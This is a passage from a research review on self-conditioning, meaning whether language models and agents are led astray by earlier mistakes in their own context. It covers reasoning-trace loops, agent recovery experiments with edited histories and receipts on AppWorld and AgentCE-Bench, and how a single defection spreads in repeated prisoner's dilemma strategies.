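| MMLU-Pro (knowledge) | 16.8% | 6.3% |
| MathVista (mathematics with pictures) | 45.9% | 47.5% |
| MMMU (knowledge with pictures) | 32.9% | 33.8% |
| LogiQA2 (logic) | 11.1% | 24.5% |

Thinking models recovered more than twice as often as non-thinking models on three of the benchmarks, about equally often on two, and less than half as often on LogiQA2. Even on MATH-500, most of the thinking models' flawed traces ended in a wrong answer. The figures may also overstate recovery for both kinds of model, because the list of flaws included lucky guesses, defined as right answers reached by wrong reasoning, and every lucky guess counts as a recovery.

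The thinking models corrected themselves in roughly 21% to 55% of responses, compared with 3% to 15% for ordinary models. To test whether these corrections helped, Nyandwi and colleagues sampled eight traces per problem from Qwen3-4B. With thinking, traces that contained a correction were 27 percentage points more likely to be right than traces without one for the same problem. Without thinking, the difference was 8 points. Comparing traces for the same problem rules out problem difficulty as an explanation, but a model may be more likely to correct itself in traces that were already going well.

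More reasoning can also undo a correct answer. *Constructing Pareto Frontiers of Optimal Reasoning Termination Methods for Overthinking* (2026) repeatedly asked six open thinking models for an answer at successive points in their traces. Accuracy usually peaked before the end of the trace, by which point it had fallen 17.0 points from its peak on GPQA but only 1.8 points on MATH. The GPQA loss is large enough to suggest that the models sometimes replace right answers with wrong ones. Some of it must be noise, though, because random variation alone tends to put a curve's peak above its final value.

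The paper reports that later steps in a trace mostly left accuracy unchanged. Harmful steps became more frequent relative to helpful ones, but their share of all steps did not grow. Self-conditioning, in which earlier errors make later ones more likely, would be expected to increase that share steadily. A simpler explanation for the change in the ratio is that a model has fewer mistakes left to correct once it has found the right answer. The results therefore support self-conditioning only weakly.

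Loops are a clearer kind of failure within a trace. Pipis and colleagues counted a response as looping if it repeated a 30-token sequence at least 20 times. At low temperature, 76% of responses from a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model looped on AIME problems, compared with 37% of responses from the 32-billion version. Another small model looped on 51% of the hardest problems and 13% of the easiest.

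A loop can begin without any copying. Pipis and colleagues give an argument about a student model that learns from a teacher's reasoning:

1. At some point in a problem, the teacher takes a useful next step with probability 1 − p, and goes back over old ground with probability p.
2. Which step is useful depends on details of the problem, and the student can't tell the right step from n − 1 others.
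3. The student's best strategy in training is to split the probability of a useful step evenly, giving (1 − p)/n to each candidate.
4. Going back is easy to learn, so it keeps its full probability p.

With p = 0.3 and n = 5, each candidate step has a probability of 0.7/5 = 14%, while going back has a probability of 30%. A student that always picks the most probable continuation therefore goes back, even though the teacher moved forward 70% of the time. The student then arrives at the same point and makes the same choice again. The researchers trained small networks on a path-finding task with these numbers, and the networks did fall into loops at low temperature.

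In this account, the first repetitions come from a gap in what the student has learned. The repeated text then makes further repetition more likely, as in the copying experiments. Raising the temperature breaks most loops, but the student's responses remain longer than the teacher's because randomness doesn't supply the missing knowledge.

*When Does In-Context Search Help?* describes another way for a trace to get stuck. If a model restarts from the middle of a failed attempt and checks only what it writes from then on, it will miss any mistake in the part it reused, and every new attempt will start from the same false statement. The model can avoid this by checking the whole attempt, including the reused part.

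### Models released since mid-2026

Apparently, no published test has planted errors in the history of a model released in the second half of 2026. The strongest models in *Contextual Drag* were GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, and the planted-error results for thinking models on the running-sum task cover only Qwen3. In October 2026, Serval was still using Qwen3 with thinking turned off, and relied on Sinha and colleagues for the claim that thinking removes the effect of earlier errors.

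Newer models still get worse on longer tasks. *ExeWorldBench* (2026) asked models to write code for three-dimensional scenes in which each event triggers the next. On one set of tasks, scores at 13 steps were roughly a fifth of those on short sequences for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 running in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. GPT-6 Astra declined much less when it ran inside Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, so the software around a model can greatly affect how well it does on long tasks.

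This decline could come from self-conditioning, but a constant error rate, longer contexts or harder scenes would also produce it. In *Hy-MultiTurn* (2026), a benchmark of long dialogues, thinking raised the scores of all five model families that let users switch it on, by 7.1 points (Kimi K2.5) to 14.0 points (Qwen 3.6 Plus). These gains are just as hard to interpret, because a model that reasons well would score higher whether or not its earlier mistakes affected it.

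The same benchmark also included a test with the assistant's replies removed from the history, leaving only the user's messages. In one type of dialogue, this reduced errors that the model had introduced into its own account of the situation. In another, it hurt performance because the earlier replies had helped the model keep track of minor requirements.

*Benchmarking the Residual* (2026) proposes a more direct approach of rerunning the later steps of such tasks with a healed, compressed or empty history. If GPT-6 Astra did no better at step 13 with a healed history than with its own, self-conditioning could not explain its decline.

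## Agents whose mistakes also change the world they act on

An agent's mistakes can affect things outside the text, such as files, databases and orders, so correcting its history may not undo them as it does in a running sum. The record is the account of events in the agent's history, and the world is the actual state of the things the agent acts on. If an agent books a flight for the wrong day, the request and the airline's confirmation are part of the record, while the ticket itself is part of the world.

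If the agent fails later on, it may be because reading its own mistake led the model to make another, as in the running sum. Or the model may take every later step correctly and still fail because the airline won't refund the ticket and the budget is gone. A failure can also leave the world in a better state than before. *ASIWorld* (Lin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) presents a survival game built for testing agents, in which an enemy's condition can persist after it knocks down the agent's character, so a lost fight may make the next one easier.

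*ChainSWE* (2026) measures the effect of an agent's earlier code separately from the effect of its transcript. The agent fixes a series of bugs in one program, in one of three modes. In the first, the benchmark replaces the agent's earlier fixes with correct ones before each new bug. In the second, the agent works with the code it has produced so far. In the third, it also gets the transcript of its work on the previous bug. In *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026) cite success rates of 58.9% per bug with correct code and 36.5% with inherited code. Inherited code alone can thus reduce an agent's successes by more than a third.

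### Annotated failures that resemble self-conditioning

Sinha and colleagues looked for self-conditioning in failed runs from three agent benchmarks: GAIA (questions for a general assistant with tools), ALFWorld (household tasks in a text simulation) and WebShop (shopping on a simulated website). Another group had already annotated each run with the reason for its failure. Sinha and colleagues read the annotations and picked out those that described an agent repeating its earlier mistakes until the run fell apart. Several of the annotators' categories fitted this description, including:

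- an inefficient plan, which is too long or illogical because of earlier errors
- misjudged progress, where the agent relies on its own earlier output to decide how far it has got
- a misattributed cause, where the agent notices a failure but its earlier output leads it to blame the wrong thing.

They estimated with this method that roughly 20% of the GAIA failures, 48% of ALFWorld failures and 33% of WebShop failures resembled self-conditioning. In one WebShop run, the agent kept rewording its search and paging through irrelevant results. In an ALFWorld run, the agent's early notes left out which objects it had visited and what it had seen there, and so did all its later notes.

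The ALFWorld example looks very much like a model continuing a pattern, but the percentages are weak evidence that earlier errors caused later ones. They come only from failed runs, so they don't measure how often successful runs also contain repeated mistakes. The definition of the first category also includes the conclusion that earlier errors made a plan bad, which an annotator can only guess from reading a run.

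Repeated mistakes can also share a cause, such as a misunderstanding of how a shop's search box works. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) suggests that such causes are common. In 35 of the runs it examined, returning the agent to its state just before the error would have been enough for it to recover. In 56 others, the agent would have gone wrong again because the fault was in the plan, the instructions or the rule for when to stop.

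Statistics on repeated attempts have a similar weakness. Yang (2026), in *Why Retrying Fails*, used results on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software bugs, to estimate that an agent's error rate per step is 7.1 times as high when a failed attempt is still in its context. If three attempts at each bug were independent, the agent should have solved 98.6% of the bugs at least once, but it solved 81.2%. Yang attributes the shortfall to the failed attempts in the context. Bugs that the agent can't solve at all would also cause a shortfall. An agent that always solves the same 76% of bugs and never solves the rest will still have solved only 76% after three attempts, although the formula for independent attempts predicts 1 − 0.24³ = 98.6%.

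Pakhomov and Nijkamp argue that a claim about the effect of an agent's history must be tested with an experiment. The researcher saves the history and the state of the environment partway through a run, changes only the history, and lets the agent continue from there. This extends the planted-error test to tasks with an environment.

Saving an environment's exact state can be difficult. Pakhomov and Nijkamp tried it in a simulated environment whose tools sometimes fail at random. Their snapshots left out the current position in the stream of random numbers that determines which calls fail. As a result, the restored copies behaved differently from the original run in 9 of the 24 tested states when tools failed 5% of the time, and in 20 when they failed 20% of the time. Comparing the copies only with one another would have missed the problem, because they agreed in all 24 states. Saving the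 position as well removed every difference.

### Loops

*DeLoop* (Chen, Singh and colleagues, 2026) defines a loop as a tool call that repeats an earlier one with the same arguments and the same result. On CodeGym, a set of tasks that require many tool calls, Qwen3-8B looped in 29.0% of tasks when it could see its full history. This rose to 57.3% when the software summarised older parts of the history to save space. Across six models working with summaries, 59.5% of runs with a loop failed, compared with 33.4% of runs without one.

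Loops use up steps, which can lead to failure, but a hard task may also cause both the loop and the failure. Agents sometimes complete a task despite looping. *Stop Going in Circles* (2026) found that an agent repeated steps in 44 of 134 ALFWorld tasks and still completed 14 of those 44. In cooking tasks, it repeated steps in 51 of 100 and completed 7 of those 51.

Keeping the latest action in the record can prevent a model from repeating it. Chen and colleagues tested this on 300 histories, each ending just before Qwen3-8B's next action. They kept the most recent tool call and its result in one version and removed them in the other. The model repeated the call in 3.3% of samples when the record included it and in 48.8% when it was removed. This is the opposite of what we would expect if loops came from copying.

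Gumaan (2026), in *Feedback That Backfires*, found the opposite in six models with at most 1.7 billion parameters. The probability of a faulty tool call, out of four possible actions, rose from 0.06 to 0.54 after the call and its error message entered the record. Most of the rise came from the wording of the call, since 83% of it remained when Gumaan replaced the error message with a neutral acknowledgement.

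The size of the models may explain part of the disagreement, but the experiments also started from different actions. Gumaan made the faulty calls by altering correct ones, for example by dropping an argument, so the models were unlikely to write them without seeing them first. Chen and colleagues used calls that the model had chosen itself and would probably choose again without a record of them. A record of a mistake can therefore lead a model to make one it otherwise wouldn't, but it can also stop the model from repeating one it was already inclined to make. In Gumaan's full runs, where the models made their own mistakes, deleting the failed call led to the most repetition.

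Feedback doesn't always stop larger models from repeating themselves. In *Do Agents Need to Plan Step-by-Step?* (2026), Gemini 3 Flash made the same tool call more than once in 30% to 45% of tasks on two question-answering benchmarks, often after an error message or an empty result. On one of the benchmarks, the share reached 66.9% when the search tool returned only one result at a time.

### Recovery without help

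Agents also correct many of their mistakes. Duan, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *When to Intervene?*, collected 1,259 runs by agents operating computers and websites. Two models marked the errors in each run, and three researchers checked every mark. The agents recovered from 725 of the 1,403 errors without outside help. They recovered from 54.8% of errors on desktop tasks and 32.8% on web tasks, though different models did the two kinds of task. Half of the recoveries on desktop tasks took no more than two steps, but the longest took 78.

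Other estimates of recovery vary widely. *ReflectPO* (Li and Cai, 2026) used a model to judge runs by Qwen3-8B on two tool-use benchmarks. Qwen3-8B recovered from only 18.7% of its wrong steps and corrected all the errors in 14.2% of the runs that contained any. In *Harness-Bench* (2026), by contrast, agents recovered after 89.8% of tool errors. Qwen3-8B is a small model, and a tool error usually comes with a message, whereas a wrong but valid action may produce no warning.

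A single uncorrected mistake seems to make an agent much less likely to complete its task. In a study by Duan and colleagues, agents completed 60.0% of tasks when they recovered from all their errors. They completed 18.0% when they recovered from only some, no better than the 20.6% when they recovered from none. We would expect this if errors did harm mainly because their effects stayed in the environment. It would also happen if tasks that are hard to finish contain errors that are hard to fix.

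*Latent Failure, Distant Repair* (2026) found that computer-use agents that recognised their earlier mistakes rarely recovered from them. It returned six agents to states from their own failed runs, between 0 and 25 steps after the original mistake, without telling them that anything was wrong. At later starting points, agents could be more likely to notice a problem but less likely to fix it. The paper suggests that the damage becomes more visible as it spreads, while the screenshot that shows how it began drops out of the agent's context.

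### Correcting the record but not the world

In *Cleaning an Agent's History Hurts When the World Still Holds the Error*, Pakhomov, Pang and colleagues cleaned a mistake from an agent's history but left it in the world, to test the usual assumption that a cleaner history is better. They used AgentCE-Bench, in which an agent fills in a grid such as a weekly meal plan. For each empty slot, the agent uses tools to work out the right value and then commits it.

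The researchers saved 319 states in which an agent was two thirds of the way through a task and had committed a wrong value. They then let another model continue from each state for up to 24 steps. They measured recovery as the share of the next three unfinished or wrongly filled slots that held the correct value at the end. The wrong value stayed in the grid at the start of every run, and only the record differed:

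| What the model saw | Recovery |
|---|---|
| The original record, including the error | 50.1% |
| The original record and a neutral note of the same length as the truthful one | 50.6% |
| The original record and a truthful note about the error | 65.8% |
| A falsified record in which the agent had committed the correct value | 43.7% |

The truthful note identified the wrong action and included the correct value and a warning that the wrong value was still in place. It raised recovery by 15.2 percentage points over the neutral note. The falsified record contained the same correct value but lowered recovery by 6.4 points from the original. If the models had simply copied whatever value they were given, the falsified record should have helped.

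Much of the note's benefit came from giving the answer. The slot it named accounted for 11.6 of the 15.2 points. In a separate experiment, a note that identified the error without correcting it had no clear effect, while a note with only the correct value raised recovery by 11.7 points. This agrees with evidence from computer-use agents that recognising an error is often not enough to fix it.

The harm from the falsified record is harder to explain. A model has little reason to return to a slot marked as correctly filled, but 4.1 of the 6.4 points lost came from other slots. Pakhomov and colleagues say they don't know how the falsified record caused those losses.

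A follow-up experiment makes the harm look less dependent on the state of the world. The researchers used the same 319 states but also corrected the grid in half of the runs. The table gives the effect of rewriting the error as a correct action, in percentage points:

| Model | Wrong value still in the grid | Correct value in the grid |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | −6.0 | −5.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | −5.1 | +2.2 |
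| GPT-5.6 Sol | −11.6 | −7.5 |

Only Claude Sonnet 5 behaved as the paper's title suggests. The rewritten record still hurt the two GPT models' performance when it matched the grid. One possible reason is that the researchers changed the action and its result but not the earlier reasoning, so the new value may not have fitted the surrounding text.

The follow-up also gives no sign of self-conditioning. Once the grid was correct, removing the error from the history didn't clearly help any of the models, as it should have if seeing the error had made them less accurate. But the error was one wrong action in a very long history. In the running sum, accuracy fell as researchers made a larger share of the earlier answers wrong, so a single mistake might do too little harm to measure.

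### Receipts that do and do not match the world

In a second experiment, Pakhomov and colleagues changed the world and the record separately. They used AppWorld, a simulation of everyday apps, such as email, with a shared database. They stopped each run after the agent had made its first successful change to the data, such as saving a draft email, and the app had returned a receipt confirming it.

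They then created four versions of each state. The receipt either confirmed success or reported that the operation had failed and changed nothing. The database either contained the change or was back in its earlier state. Each receipt was therefore true in one version of the world and false in the other. GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5 continued from all four versions of 65 tasks, twice each, for a total of 1,040 runs. The table shows how often they completed the whole task:

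| | Success receipt | Failure receipt | Effect of the success receipt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change missing from the database | 28.46% | 45.38% | −16.92 points |
| Change present in the database | 48.85% | 38.46% | +10.39 points |

The interaction is the difference between the two effects in the last column. It measures how much the value of a success receipt depends on the world:

(48.85 − 38.46) − (28.46 − 45.38) = 10.39 + 16.92 = 27.31 points

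On average, a false receipt lowered the completion rate by half of this, or about 14 points. With a true failure receipt, the models completed 45.38% of tasks, only 3.47 points below the rate with a true success receipt, even though they still had to make the change.

A false receipt can lead a model to skip a needed retry or repeat a step that had already worked. After a success receipt, the models made the same request again in 52.7% of runs when the change was missing and in 10.4% when it was present. They must often have checked the database or noticed a problem, but in nearly half of the runs with a missing change they never repeated the request. In tasks where the original step had added a new entry, Claude Sonnet 5 added a second copy in 51% of runs after a false failure receipt, compared with 4% after a true success receipt.

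*Lost in Recovery* (2026) describes a similar problem in agents that use a computer through its screen. After an imperfect attempt to restore an earlier state, a terminal window covered the screen where a font menu should have been. The agent carried on as if the menu were still open.

The researchers ran the AppWorld experiment on six more models. The interaction was positive in six of the eight models at the 97.5% confidence level, and in seven at the 95% level. It reached about 62 points in Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-4o. The exception, GPT-4o-mini, repeated the request in more than half of its runs in every version, so it may have made little use of the receipt.

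### Limits of the history-cleaning experiments

Most of the models inherited another model's history. On AgentCE-Bench, Gemini 3.7 Flash and GPT-5.6 Luna made the original mistakes, and neither took part in the continuations. Those results therefore show what happens when one model takes over another's task, and the effect might differ when a model continues its own work. On AppWorld, however, GPT-5.5 continued its own runs, and its interaction was 39 points. In Ni's experiments with worked solutions, whether a solution appeared as the model's own also made little difference.

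The two corrections on AgentCE-Bench differed in more than truthfulness. The truthful note appeared in a user's message and indicated that work remained, while the falsified record showed the agent's own action and implied that the slot was finished. Tsui found that models correct errors more readily in a user's message than in their own replies, so the note may have had an advantage for that reason alone. Testing a false note and a truthful edit to the agent's own action would help separate these explanations.

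The AppWorld receipts have a similar problem. The failure receipt included an explicit statement that no data had changed, while the success receipt was often just a short confirmation. This difference could explain some of the duplicate entries.

The 24-step limit may also have affected the AgentCE-Bench results, because 71% of the runs reached it. But it can't have created the gap between the effects of the two corrections, which was already 26.2 points after six steps and was 21.6 points at the end.

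The researchers chose the states and the edits, so the experiments don't show how often records mislead agents in ordinary use. In the original AppWorld runs, every change reported as successful was in the database, so every false receipt there was artificial. Misleading records arose naturally on AgentCE-Bench. Agents declared 1,074 of the original tasks finished, and in 393 of these the grid held a wrong value that a receipt had confirmed. The receipt was accurate, since the grid had accepted the value, but the agent may have taken the receipt to mean that the value was right.

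### When a recorded mistake helps

*Same Error, Different Recovery* (2026) describes a view among practitioners that failed actions should stay in the context so the model can see the evidence and stop repeating them. *StateWise* (2026) gives a related reason to be cautious about deleting text. When researchers removed a corrupted entry from an agent's stored memory, the agent did less harm but also lost information it needed to finish the task.

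Duan and colleagues found some evidence that recovering from one error helps an agent recover from later ones. They examined all 613 pairs of errors in which the agent had recovered from the earlier error before making the later one. When both errors were of the same type, such as typing into the wrong field twice, the agent recovered from the later one 76.0% of the time, compared with 47.5% when the types differed. When agents recovered from both errors, the later recovery took no more steps than the earlier one in 79.4% of same-type pairs and 52.5% of the others.

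The agent may have reused a repair that it could see in its record. But some types of error are easy to fix, and an agent that has fixed one will probably fix the next even if it doesn't remember the first. There is no comparison with later errors of the same type when the earlier repair is no longer in the context. A few runs could also strongly influence the result, since a run in which an agent makes and fixes the same mistake five times contributes ten pairs.

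These figures also don't show whether the agents made fewer mistakes. In each of the 200 same-type pairs, the agent repeated a kind of error it had already fixed. The first error and its repair may have made the second error both more likely and easier to correct. Self-conditioning and learning from mistakes could therefore occur in the same run.

An agent's record can show that an action failed and what worked instead, whereas nothing in the running-sum task's history marks a wrong total as wrong. The results from AppWorld and *DeLoop* suggest that accurate feedback of this kind usually helps more than it harms, at least in models larger than the ones Gumaan tested. It is plausible that a visible repair also makes the next repair easier, but the evidence is weaker, and there is even less reason to think that it prevents the next mistake.

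A stronger test would start after an agent has made a mistake and fully repaired it. Researchers could give the agent either the true record, with the error and the repair, or an edited one in which it got the step right the first time. The world would be the same in both cases, so any difference in later error rates would come from the record. If the agent made more mistakes with the true record, that would mean repaired errors still cause self-conditioning. If it made fewer, that would mean it had learned from the repair.

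## How one stray defection spreads in a repeated game

When an agent makes a wrong move in a game with another player, the lasting damage may come from how that player responds. Game theorists studied this problem long before language models existed, mostly using the repeated prisoner's dilemma. They found that one mistake can ruin a long game even if neither player makes another.

### The game and the slip

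In the prisoner's dilemma, two players choose at the same moment whether to cooperate or defect. Boerlijst, Nowak and Sigmund (1997), in *Equal Pay for all Prisoners / The Logic of Contrition*, use these payoffs:

| Points for the player | Partner cooperates | Partner defects |
|---|---|---|
| Player cooperates | 3 | 0 |
| Player defects | 5 | 1 |

A player earns more by defecting whatever the partner does, getting 5 points instead of 3 if the partner cooperates and 1 instead of 0 if the partner defects. But if both players defect, each gets 1 point instead of the 3 they would get by both cooperating. In the repeated game, the same two players meet round after round and can respond to each other's earlier moves, which can make cooperation worthwhile.

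A strategy is a rule for choosing each move from the history so far. A slip is an unintended move, such as a defection by a player whose strategy was to cooperate. *Evolutionary dynamics, intrinsic noise and cycles of co-operation* (2010) uses the older name, "trembling-hand" error, for when a player decides on one move but makes the other.

### One slip under four strategies

In the table below, both players use the same strategy, and the first player defects by mistake in round 2. Each pair of letters shows the first player's move, then the partner's (C for cooperate, D for defect).

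| Strategy | Round 1 | Round 2 (slip) | Round 3 | Round 4 | Round 5 | Later average per player |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grim trigger | CC | DC | DD | DD | DD | 1 |
| Tit-for-tat | CC | DC | CD | DC | CD | 2.5 |
| Win-stay lose-shift | CC | DC | DD | CC | CC | 3 |
| Contrite tit-for-tat | CC | DC | CD | CC | CC | 3 |

A player using grim trigger cooperates until someone defects, then defects for the rest of the game. In this version a player's own slip also counts as a defection, so after a slip in round 2, both players defect from round 3. Zagorsky, Reiter and colleagues (2013), in *Forgiver triumphs in alternating Prisoner's Dilemma*, assume that players don't notice their own slips. The player who slipped would then cooperate once more before reacting to the partner's punishment, so mutual defection would start one round later. If each player slips in 2% of rounds, more than half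 of grim pairs will have stopped cooperating within 18 rounds.

Tit-for-tat cooperates first and then copies the partner's last move. After the slip, the first player cooperates again because the partner cooperated in round 2, but the partner copies the slip and defects. They then swap roles every round, each earning 5 and 0 in turn, until another slip breaks the pattern. If the player who was about to defect cooperates by accident, the pair returns to cooperation. If the player who was about to cooperate defects, they get stuck in mutual defection. Boerlijst and colleagues calculate that, with occasional slips over a very long game, all four outcomes become equally common. The average is then (3 + 0 + 5 + 1)/4 = 2.25 points per round, however rare the slips are, because rarer slips only make each phase last longer.

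Win-stay lose-shift, also called Pavlov, repeats its last move if it earned 5 or 3 points and switches if it earned 1 or 0. Suppose both players use it and one defects by mistake. That player earns 5 and so defects again, while its partner earns 0 and switches to defection. Both then earn 1 and switch back to cooperation. Nowak and Sigmund (1993), in *A strategy of win-stay, lose-shift*, reported that it did unexpectedly well in evolutionary simulations.

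Cooperation returns quickly, but only the partner loses points. Over rounds 2 and 3, the first player earns 5 + 1 = 6 points, the same as from two rounds of cooperation, while the partner earns 1 instead of 6. With these payoffs, a player therefore loses nothing by defecting on purpose. Boerlijst and colleagues show that win-stay lose-shift resists invasion by other strategies only if defecting against a cooperator earns less than the 5 points it does here.

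Dal Bó and Pujals (2018) give a more general argument for forgiveness in *The Evolutionary Robustness of Forgiveness and Cooperation*. They prove that, when mistakes are rare and players are patient, no unforgiving strategy can reliably keep out competitors, because it loses too many points after a mistake. Win-stay lose-shift can reliably keep competitors out, although they note that experiments on repeated games have found little evidence that people use it.

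These results assume that both players move at once. Zagorsky and colleagues had players take turns instead, and neither tit-for-tat nor win-stay lose-shift recovered from a slip. In their 100-round games, two players who always cooperated would earn 200 points each. With mistakes in 5% of moves, a player facing a copy of itself averaged 104.5 points with tit-for-tat, 106.5 with win-stay lose-shift, and 174.8 with a strategy they call Forgiver. Forgiver answers a defection with one of its own, then cooperates whatever the partner does. Agents that exchange messages usually take turns, so a strategy that recovers from slips in the simultaneous game may not work for them.

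### Generosity and contrition

Tit-for-tat needs only a small change to recover from slips. Generous tit-for-tat always answers cooperation with cooperation, but answers only two thirds of defections with defection. After a slip, whichever player was just defected against has a one in three chance of cooperating and ending the retaliation, so a slip leads to two retaliatory defections on average. This generosity does worse against a partner who always defects, because the generous player still cooperates in a third of rounds.

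Contrite tit-for-tat distinguishes justified defections from unprovoked ones. A player who defects without provocation loses its good standing and regains it by cooperating. A player in good standing defects only against a partner in bad standing, and keeps its good standing after doing so. In the table, the first player accepts one round of punishment, and then both players return to cooperating. Each earns 5 points over the two rounds instead of 6.

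Whether generosity or contrition works better depends on the opponents. Wu and Axelrod (1995) found in *How to Cope with Noise in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* that generosity was highly effective against players who had not adapted to mistakes, and that contrition was even better at restoring cooperation among players who had.

Boerlijst and colleagues show that contrite players recover from a wrong move but not from a wrong belief about the partner's move. If one contrite player wrongly thinks the other has defected without cause, it retaliates and considers itself justified. The partner sees an unprovoked attack and retaliates too, and the two then take turns defecting, like two tit-for-tat players. Win-stay lose-shift recovers from both kinds of mistake. A language model normally has an exact list of the moves in its context, so it would be wrong about its partner's move only if it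 misread the list or received a false one.

### Four probabilities and three tendencies

All the strategies in the table use only the previous round's moves, except contrite tit-for-tat, which also tracks standing. A memory-one strategy of this kind consists of an opening move and four probabilities of cooperating, one for each pair of previous moves. Here p(CD) is the probability that a player cooperates after it cooperated and its partner defected, and p(CC), p(DC) and p(DD) are defined the same way.

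Han, Huynh and colleagues (2026), in *Payoff scaling shapes cooperation in LLM agents across languages*, split the four probabilities into an average level and three differences:

- reciprocity, the tendency to answer the partner's previous move in kind: [p(CC) + p(DC)]/2 − [p(CD) + p(DD)]/2
- persistence, the tendency to repeat one's own previous move whatever the partner did: [p(CC) + p(CD)]/2 − [p(DC) + p(DD)]/2
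- matching, the tendency to cooperate after both players made the same move: [p(CC) + p(DD)]/2 − [p(CD) + p(DC)]/2.

The last row of the next table is an invented player who pays no attention to the partner.

| Strategy | p(CC) | p(CD) | p(DC) | p(DD) | Reciprocity | Persistence | Matching |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tit-for-tat | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Generous tit-for-tat | 1 | 1/3 | 1 | 1/3 | 2/3 | 0 | 0 |
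| Win-stay lose-shift | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Grim trigger | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Persistent player | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0 | 0.78 | 0 |

*Comparing reactive and memory-one strategies of direct reciprocity* (2016) calls strategies "reactive" if they depend only on the partner's last move. Both versions of tit-for-tat here are reactive, which is why their persistence is zero. A reactive player can prolong a cycle of retaliation, but it never defects merely because it defected last time.

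Han and colleagues warn against the common shortcut of measuring reciprocity by comparing p(CD) with p(DC). The difference p(CD) − p(DC) equals persistence minus reciprocity. A player with a reciprocity of 0.2 and a persistence of 0.6 rewards cooperation and punishes defection, but its score of 0.4 might make it seem to do the opposite.

### Defection that lasts without a quarrel

Persistence can turn one defection into a long run of them even if the partner never retaliates. Against a partner who always cooperates, the persistent player in the table cooperates with probability 0.98 after cooperating in the previous round, but only 0.20 after defecting. A run of defections therefore lasts 1/0.20 = 5 rounds on average.

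Let x be the share of rounds in which the player cooperates in the long run. This share must stay the same from one round to the next:

x = 0.98x + 0.20(1 − x), so x = 0.20/0.22, or about 91%

The player defects in 9% of rounds, more than four times the 2% it would reach without persistence, although its chance of starting to defect is the same. The feedback model for error rates multiplied mistakes in a similar way, but it used the share of errors in the whole history rather than only the last move.

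The result depends heavily on the chance of returning to cooperation. If it drops from 0.20 to 0.02, a run of defections lasts 50 rounds on average, and long-run cooperation falls to 0.02/0.04 = 50%. The effect of a slip also fades more slowly. Ten rounds after a defection, the player is still 66 percentage points more likely to defect than if it had cooperated in that round, compared with 8 points when the chance of returning is 0.20.

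The payoffs don't correct this. At 50% cooperation, the player averages 4 points a round and the partner 1.5, so a player trying only to maximize its points would have no reason to stop defecting.

Testing a player against an always-cooperating partner can show that retaliation isn't needed, but not which tendency is at work. Since the partner never defects, only p(CC) and p(DC) matter. A win-stay lose-shift player with a 2% slip rate has p(CC) = 0.98 and p(DC) = 0.02, the same as the more persistent player, so it also cooperates half of the time. So does grim trigger with the same slip rate. Win-stay lose-shift keeps defecting here because it is winning, and it would stop after one round of mutual defection. To tell these players apart, an experimenter needs a partner who sometimes defects.

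### Three routes to lasting defection

A slip can lead to lasting defection in three ways. The partner may retaliate, as in tit-for-tat. The player may repeat its own last move, as the persistent player does. Or the player may take the defection in its record as evidence of its own policy, and then play as a defector would.

The third possibility doesn't arise with the textbook strategies, because they fix the player's rule from the start. A language model chooses its next move based on its context, where a defection looks the same whether or not it was intended. If the software has deleted the old reasoning trace, the context may no longer show that the move was a slip. This would be a case of what Ortega and colleagues call self-delusion, in which a model treats its own output as evidence.

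Suppose 90% of the players in a model's training text are cooperators, who defect in 2% of rounds, and 10% are defectors, who defect in 90%. The model continues its own record as if one of these players had produced it. If it defects in round 1, its chance of defecting again in round 2 is 75%. If it first defects after one round of cooperation, its chance of defecting again in the next round is 32%. If it first defects after two rounds of cooperation, that chance is only 6%. Earlier cooperation therefore makes this model less likely to repeat a defection, whereas the persistent player, which simply tends to repeat its last move, has an 80% chance of defecting again no matter how long it cooperated before.

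Experimenters could separate the three by changing the partner and the record:

| Why defection continues | If the partner always cooperates | If the player's record shows the slip as cooperation |
|---|---|---|
| The partner retaliates | it stops | it can continue, because the partner still knows |
| The player repeats its last move | it continues | it stops |
| The player reads the slip as its policy | it continues | it stops |

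A model that defects again after a slip may be repeating its last move, or it may be reading the slip as its policy. Researchers could separate these explanations by keeping the last move the same and varying the older ones, or by adding a note that the defection was an accident. The note should help a model that infers its policy from its past moves, but make little difference to one that merely repeats its last move. Contrite tit-for-tat shows that a player can also respond to its own defection in the opposite way, by treating it as a wrong to make up for.

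The three can also occur together. A tit-for-tat partner answers each of the persistent player's five defections with one of its own. The persistent player ignores these, but a player that also reciprocated somewhat would defect more in response, and its record would look more and more like a defector's.

### Incoherent play

Lasting defection can be consistent, as when a grim player writes "my partner defected, so I will never cooperate again" and then always defects. Play is incoherent when the moves fit neither a stable strategy nor the stated reasons. For example, suppose a model says throughout a game that it will cooperate as long as its partner does, and its partner always cooperates. After a round in which both cooperated, the model cooperates again 98% of the time early in the game but only 60% later. Under a fixed memory-one strategy this rate would stay the same, and nothing the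 model wrote explains the change.

Play can be irregular without being incoherent. A generous player forgives defections at random, and *Cooperation in alternating interactions with memory constraints* shows that, when players take turns and sometimes make errors, every stable cooperative memory-one strategy has to randomise. A player can also follow a consistent rule that has no name. Han and colleagues found that most of their language models' games matched no textbook strategy exactly, but those games were not necessarily incoherent.

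Self-conditioning could make a model's play incoherent after a single stray defection. Suppose a model states a cooperative plan and then defects by mistake. On its next turn, the instructions and the partner's moves make cooperation more likely, but its own last move makes defection more likely. Because the software picks tokens with some randomness, the model sometimes cooperates and sometimes defects. Its record soon contains a mixture of moves that have little to do with what the partner did, and the model may continue that pattern. Halawi and colleagues saw something similar when randomly chosen labels in the prompt made GPT-J less accurate. If the model's written plans stay in the context, the record also includes plans it didn't follow, so it might keep writing sensible reasons that no longer determine its moves.

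A model that misunderstands the game would also play incoherently, but should do so from the first round. If self-conditioning is the cause, play should be coherent until the first slip and become coherent again when an experimenter rewrites the earlier moves to fit the plan.

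## What language models do after a defection

In several of the many experiments where language models played repeated games, a model kept defecting after a single defection. Most of these experiments can't show whether the model did so because of its own earlier move. In the best-known result, the model kept defecting after its partner defected once.

### After the partner's defection

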